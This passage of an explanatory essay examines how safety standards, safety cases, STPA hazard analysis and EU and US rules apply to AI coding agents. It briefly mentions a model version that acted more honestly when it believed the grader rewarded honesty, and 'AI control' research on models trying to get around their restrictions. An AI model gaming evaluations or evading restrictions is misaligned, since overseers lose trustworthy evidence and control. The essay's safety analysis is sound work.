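Even a narrow model has trouble reaching the reliability of a conventional safety function. Suppose a company replaces the light curtain on its press with a camera and a model that recognises hands. Workers reach in 2,500 times a year, and the press runs for 2,000 hours. If every missed hand means an injury, the earlier limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour gives:

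allowed misses per hand = (5 × 10⁻⁸ × 2,000) ÷ 2,500 = 4 × 10⁻⁸

The model could miss at most one hand in 25 million. To show this with 99% confidence, the company would need about 115 million representative tests without a miss. A light curtain avoids this problem because any object that blocks the beam triggers it, so the company doesn't have to test it on every kind of glove.

The main objection to extending the standards to a coding agent is that, while engineers can label pictures by whether they contain a hand, nobody can label every possible action in a company's software as safe or unsafe. Whether an action is safe often depends on what else is going on in the company.

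### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lets developers justify their own methods instead of following prescribed ones. Feakins and colleagues trace its formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

A safety case for a coding agent might claim that the agent won't permanently destroy customers' data. The argument could be that the agent's account can't delete live tables, that the backups are under a separate account, and that any change to these permissions needs review. The evidence would include the permission settings, attempts to break them, and a successful trial of restoring the data. A critic can attack a particular step, for example by pointing out that the agent could still corrupt records without deleting them.

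UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, first appeared in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It lists what the developer's safety case must address, requires an independent assessment and calls for the developer to keep checking the case against experience on the road. It doesn't prescribe a design or an acceptable crash rate.

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its recently completed safety case had not dealt with the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, and had treated the work as a paper exercise.

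AI developers took up safety cases around 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published outlines of them. A typical safety case is an argument that a model can't carry out some catastrophic act, such as a serious cyberattack, or that safeguards would prevent it.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law, object that these arguments focus on the decision to release a finished model. In older industries, the case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. For an AI model, it would cover what the developers put in the training data, how they trained the model, what they did about each hazard and who accepted the remaining risk. They recommend a hazard log, a running record of known hazards and the actions taken against them.

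They also object to counting only catastrophes as hazards. One influential framework sets the threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A wrong training goal may cause small harms in one setting and large ones in another, so a developer who records it as a hazard only when the harm passes the threshold could miss the early warnings.

This criticism is strongest for models that might behave differently during tests, such as the late version of o3 that became more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For such a model, good test results need support from evidence about its training. The criticism is weaker where a model plainly can't do something. If a model fails at every step of a cyberattack even when experts help it, evidence about its training adds little. But developers can argue from inability less often as models become more capable. Feakins and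 colleagues illustrate their alternative with an example argument but don't show that it reduces accidents, so its benefits are still a matter of judgement.

Catastrophic risks also create a problem for the usual British test, under which a company may stop adding precautions once their cost is grossly disproportionate to their benefit. Feakins and colleagues observe that if the severity of human extinction is infinite, so is the risk, however small its probability. They suggest that the cost test makes this manageable, but reducing the probability of an infinite harm has an infinite benefit, so no precaution would ever cost too much. A company can apply the test only with a finite estimate of the harm. If a failure would cost $10 billion and a precaution halves its probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the benefit is $5 million, and the company would have to show that the precaution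 costs far more than that before rejecting it.

### Finding hazards in the chain of control

Every safety case depends on the hazards its writers thought of. Analysts can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, to find hazards without assuming that a component must fail. They list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of which people and machines control what, and ask how each command could be unsafe. They then work out what might lead to each unsafe command and which constraints would prevent it. The car and aerospace industries use the method.

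For a coding agent, one such command is to run the tests:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it when needed | An untested repair goes live |
| The agent gives it in the wrong circumstances | The tests share a database with the live site |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The tests start before a backup has finished |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | The tests stop halfway and leave records incomplete |

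The second row describes the hazard in the Replit reconstruction. Anyone who knows that case will find the hazard easily, so the example doesn't show that analysts would have found it beforehand. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried a harder application, a published safety case for an AI system that might work against its developers. The analysis identified causes that less structured methods might miss. Researchers would still need to compare several methods on systems that are known to have later had accidents, without telling the analysts about them.

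STPA also needs an accurate diagram of who controls what. In a factory, the diagram becomes outdated when engineers rebuild something, but an agent can make it outdated during a task by writing a script that runs every night or by starting another agent. The diagram is therefore reliable only if something outside the agent prevents the agent from creating new connections.

### What European and American rules require

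The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has two lists of equipment that needs special approval (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023). Manufacturers of equipment on the less strict list, such as metalworking presses and devices that detect people, can often assess their own products if they follow recognised standards. Equipment on the stricter list needs an independent assessment, and this list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning". A press guard that relied on such a component would therefore move to the stricter list.

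The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The word clearly covers a machine that keeps learning in use, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that stopped learning before sale. This matters because most models in products today don't learn in use.

Under the regulation, a self-evolving machine must not act outside its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times. Safety software must be able to record data about its decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards from the way the machine is expected to evolve. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Much of this amounts to a legal requirement for runtime assurance, which is straightforward for a robot arm that paints car doors but harder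 for a household robot whose owner can ask for almost anything.

These rules cover machines with moving parts, so they don't apply to a coding agent. The EU AI Act covers software, and until this year it also applied in full to machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 ended most of the overlap. By 2 August 2028, the European Commission must add the AI Act's main technical requirements to the machinery rules. Until then, machinery makers can use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance.

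The same amendment, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the harmonised standards. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* identifies it as EN 18286:2026, on quality management, which covers how a company organises its work. The more technical standards on risk, human oversight and cybersecurity are still to come. European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the drafting process is also in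 dispute, with the EU's ombudswoman calling for more openness in November 2026.

Neither the AI Act nor its draft standards treat "agent" as a legal category. Nannini and colleagues explain that the duties that apply to an agent depend on what it does and whom it affects. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a coding agent is usually subject only to transparency duties, plus cybersecurity rules if its code goes into digital products. They conclude that no EU law requires an ordinary software agent to be safe in the wider sense before it goes on sale.

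The draft standards address some problems of open-ended reasoning in high-risk agents. Developers would have to consider an agent's autonomy when assessing its risks, and the cybersecurity draft identifies open-ended code execution as a hazard.

Change is the hardest problem for these rules. A high-risk system needs a new assessment if somebody modifies it substantially in a way that the original assessment didn't foresee. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent can choose among documented tools without triggering this rule, but may need a new assessment if it continues training after release. An agent whose behaviour changes gradually through its stored memory is harder to classify, because there is no single moment of change. If its developer can't detect that drift, they argue, the agent can't meet the Act's requirements at all. They wrote in April 2026, before the postponement, so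 their warning now applies from December 2027. They advise keeping dated records of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, so that the developer can tell a real change from ordinary variation between runs.

Companies that make general-purpose models have a separate code of practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the code's requirement that companies assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking their most serious risks. Other safety-critical industries divide responsibility in much the same way, and Uber's lack of a safety management system in Tempe shows why. As European Parliament Research points out, following the code doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

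Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Component Testing* that the US Food and Drug Administration has finalized its guidance on plans for future changes to medical devices that use AI, but that its guidance on managing those devices throughout their working lives is still a draft. Neither document covers coding agents, because they aren't medical devices.

### How much of the older engineering carries over?

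Feakins and colleagues think most existing safety practice can be applied to machines that reason. Hazard logs, named owners for each risk and reviews of every change don't depend on how a machine computes, and HSE's accident studies suggest that people often make mistakes in these areas. Al-Refai and colleagues similarly hope for graded certification across industries, like that in aviation and cars. Feakins and colleagues also see a resemblance between safety integrity levels and the levels that AI companies use to match safeguards to dangerous capabilities. The resemblance is loose because an integrity level limits a failure rate, while a company's level reflects what its model can do. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge long-standing doubts about integrity levels and expect many quantitative methods to struggle with general-purpose AI.

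A narrower view is that only the limits on action can be applied to machines that reason. The draft of IEC 61508 gives some support to this view, because it would exclude AI software for which adequate methods don't exist but still allow a conventional guard around it. Research on "AI control" similarly studies how to use a model safely even if the model is trying to get around its restrictions. The great advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour. But it does little about harm from the output a model is used to produce, such as bad advice or a subtle flaw in a program, and tighter limits make an agent less useful.

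Others believe that general-purpose systems need new methods. Mirto and colleagues argue that testers need to judge an agent's whole sequence of actions in realistic surroundings, because each part can work correctly while the combination fails. Of the 262 papers they reviewed, 105 mainly concerned agents' behaviour, but only 14 concerned whether results stay valid over time. These counts don't show which methods work. Nannini and colleagues say that no one has yet published the tools needed to evaluate drift in systems of several agents. Neither group wants to discard the older methods, and Mirto and colleagues call established software testing essential.

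The three views differ least about an agent that can damage a database and most about one that can persuade, advise or plan. The disagreement depends on whether people can describe the danger in terms that a simple device can check. It also depends on how good the machine is at finding gaps in its restrictions, since a guard that contains today's agent may not contain a more capable one.

### What a company can do with a coding agent today

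The older standards assume a complete specification, repeatable behaviour, a known list of hazards, a fixed design and a safe state. A company can meet each of these partly:

| Assumption | What the company can do now | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Complete specification | State exactly what the agent can reach and change | Nobody can state exactly what makes a repair good |
| Repeatable behaviour | Run its own typical tasks many times and measure the failures | The rate may change with a new kind of task |
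| Known hazards | List what the agent could damage and analyse each command | Harmless steps can combine into a harmful one |
| Fixed design | Stay on one model version and review new tools and permissions | The agent changes the software around it |
| Safe state | Use copies, backups, grouped database changes and delays | Some actions affect people outside the company |

Showing that serious damage is rarer than one task in 1,000 requires 4,600 supervised tasks, which would take 46 days at 100 tasks a day. If the company changes models every three months, half of each model's working life would pass before the evidence was complete. Simulated tasks are quicker, but they can test how the agent deals with hazards like a shared test database only if the simulation includes them.

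The company can also assess the guard separately from the agent. It can verify the database's permissions, try to break them and rehearse restoring the backups, and much of that work stays valid when the model changes. It could therefore make a good safety case today that the agent won't permanently destroy the customer database. It has no comparable way to show that the agent's code contains no subtle security flaw, so it still depends on tests and reviewers, and no standard yet specifies how much confidence they justify.
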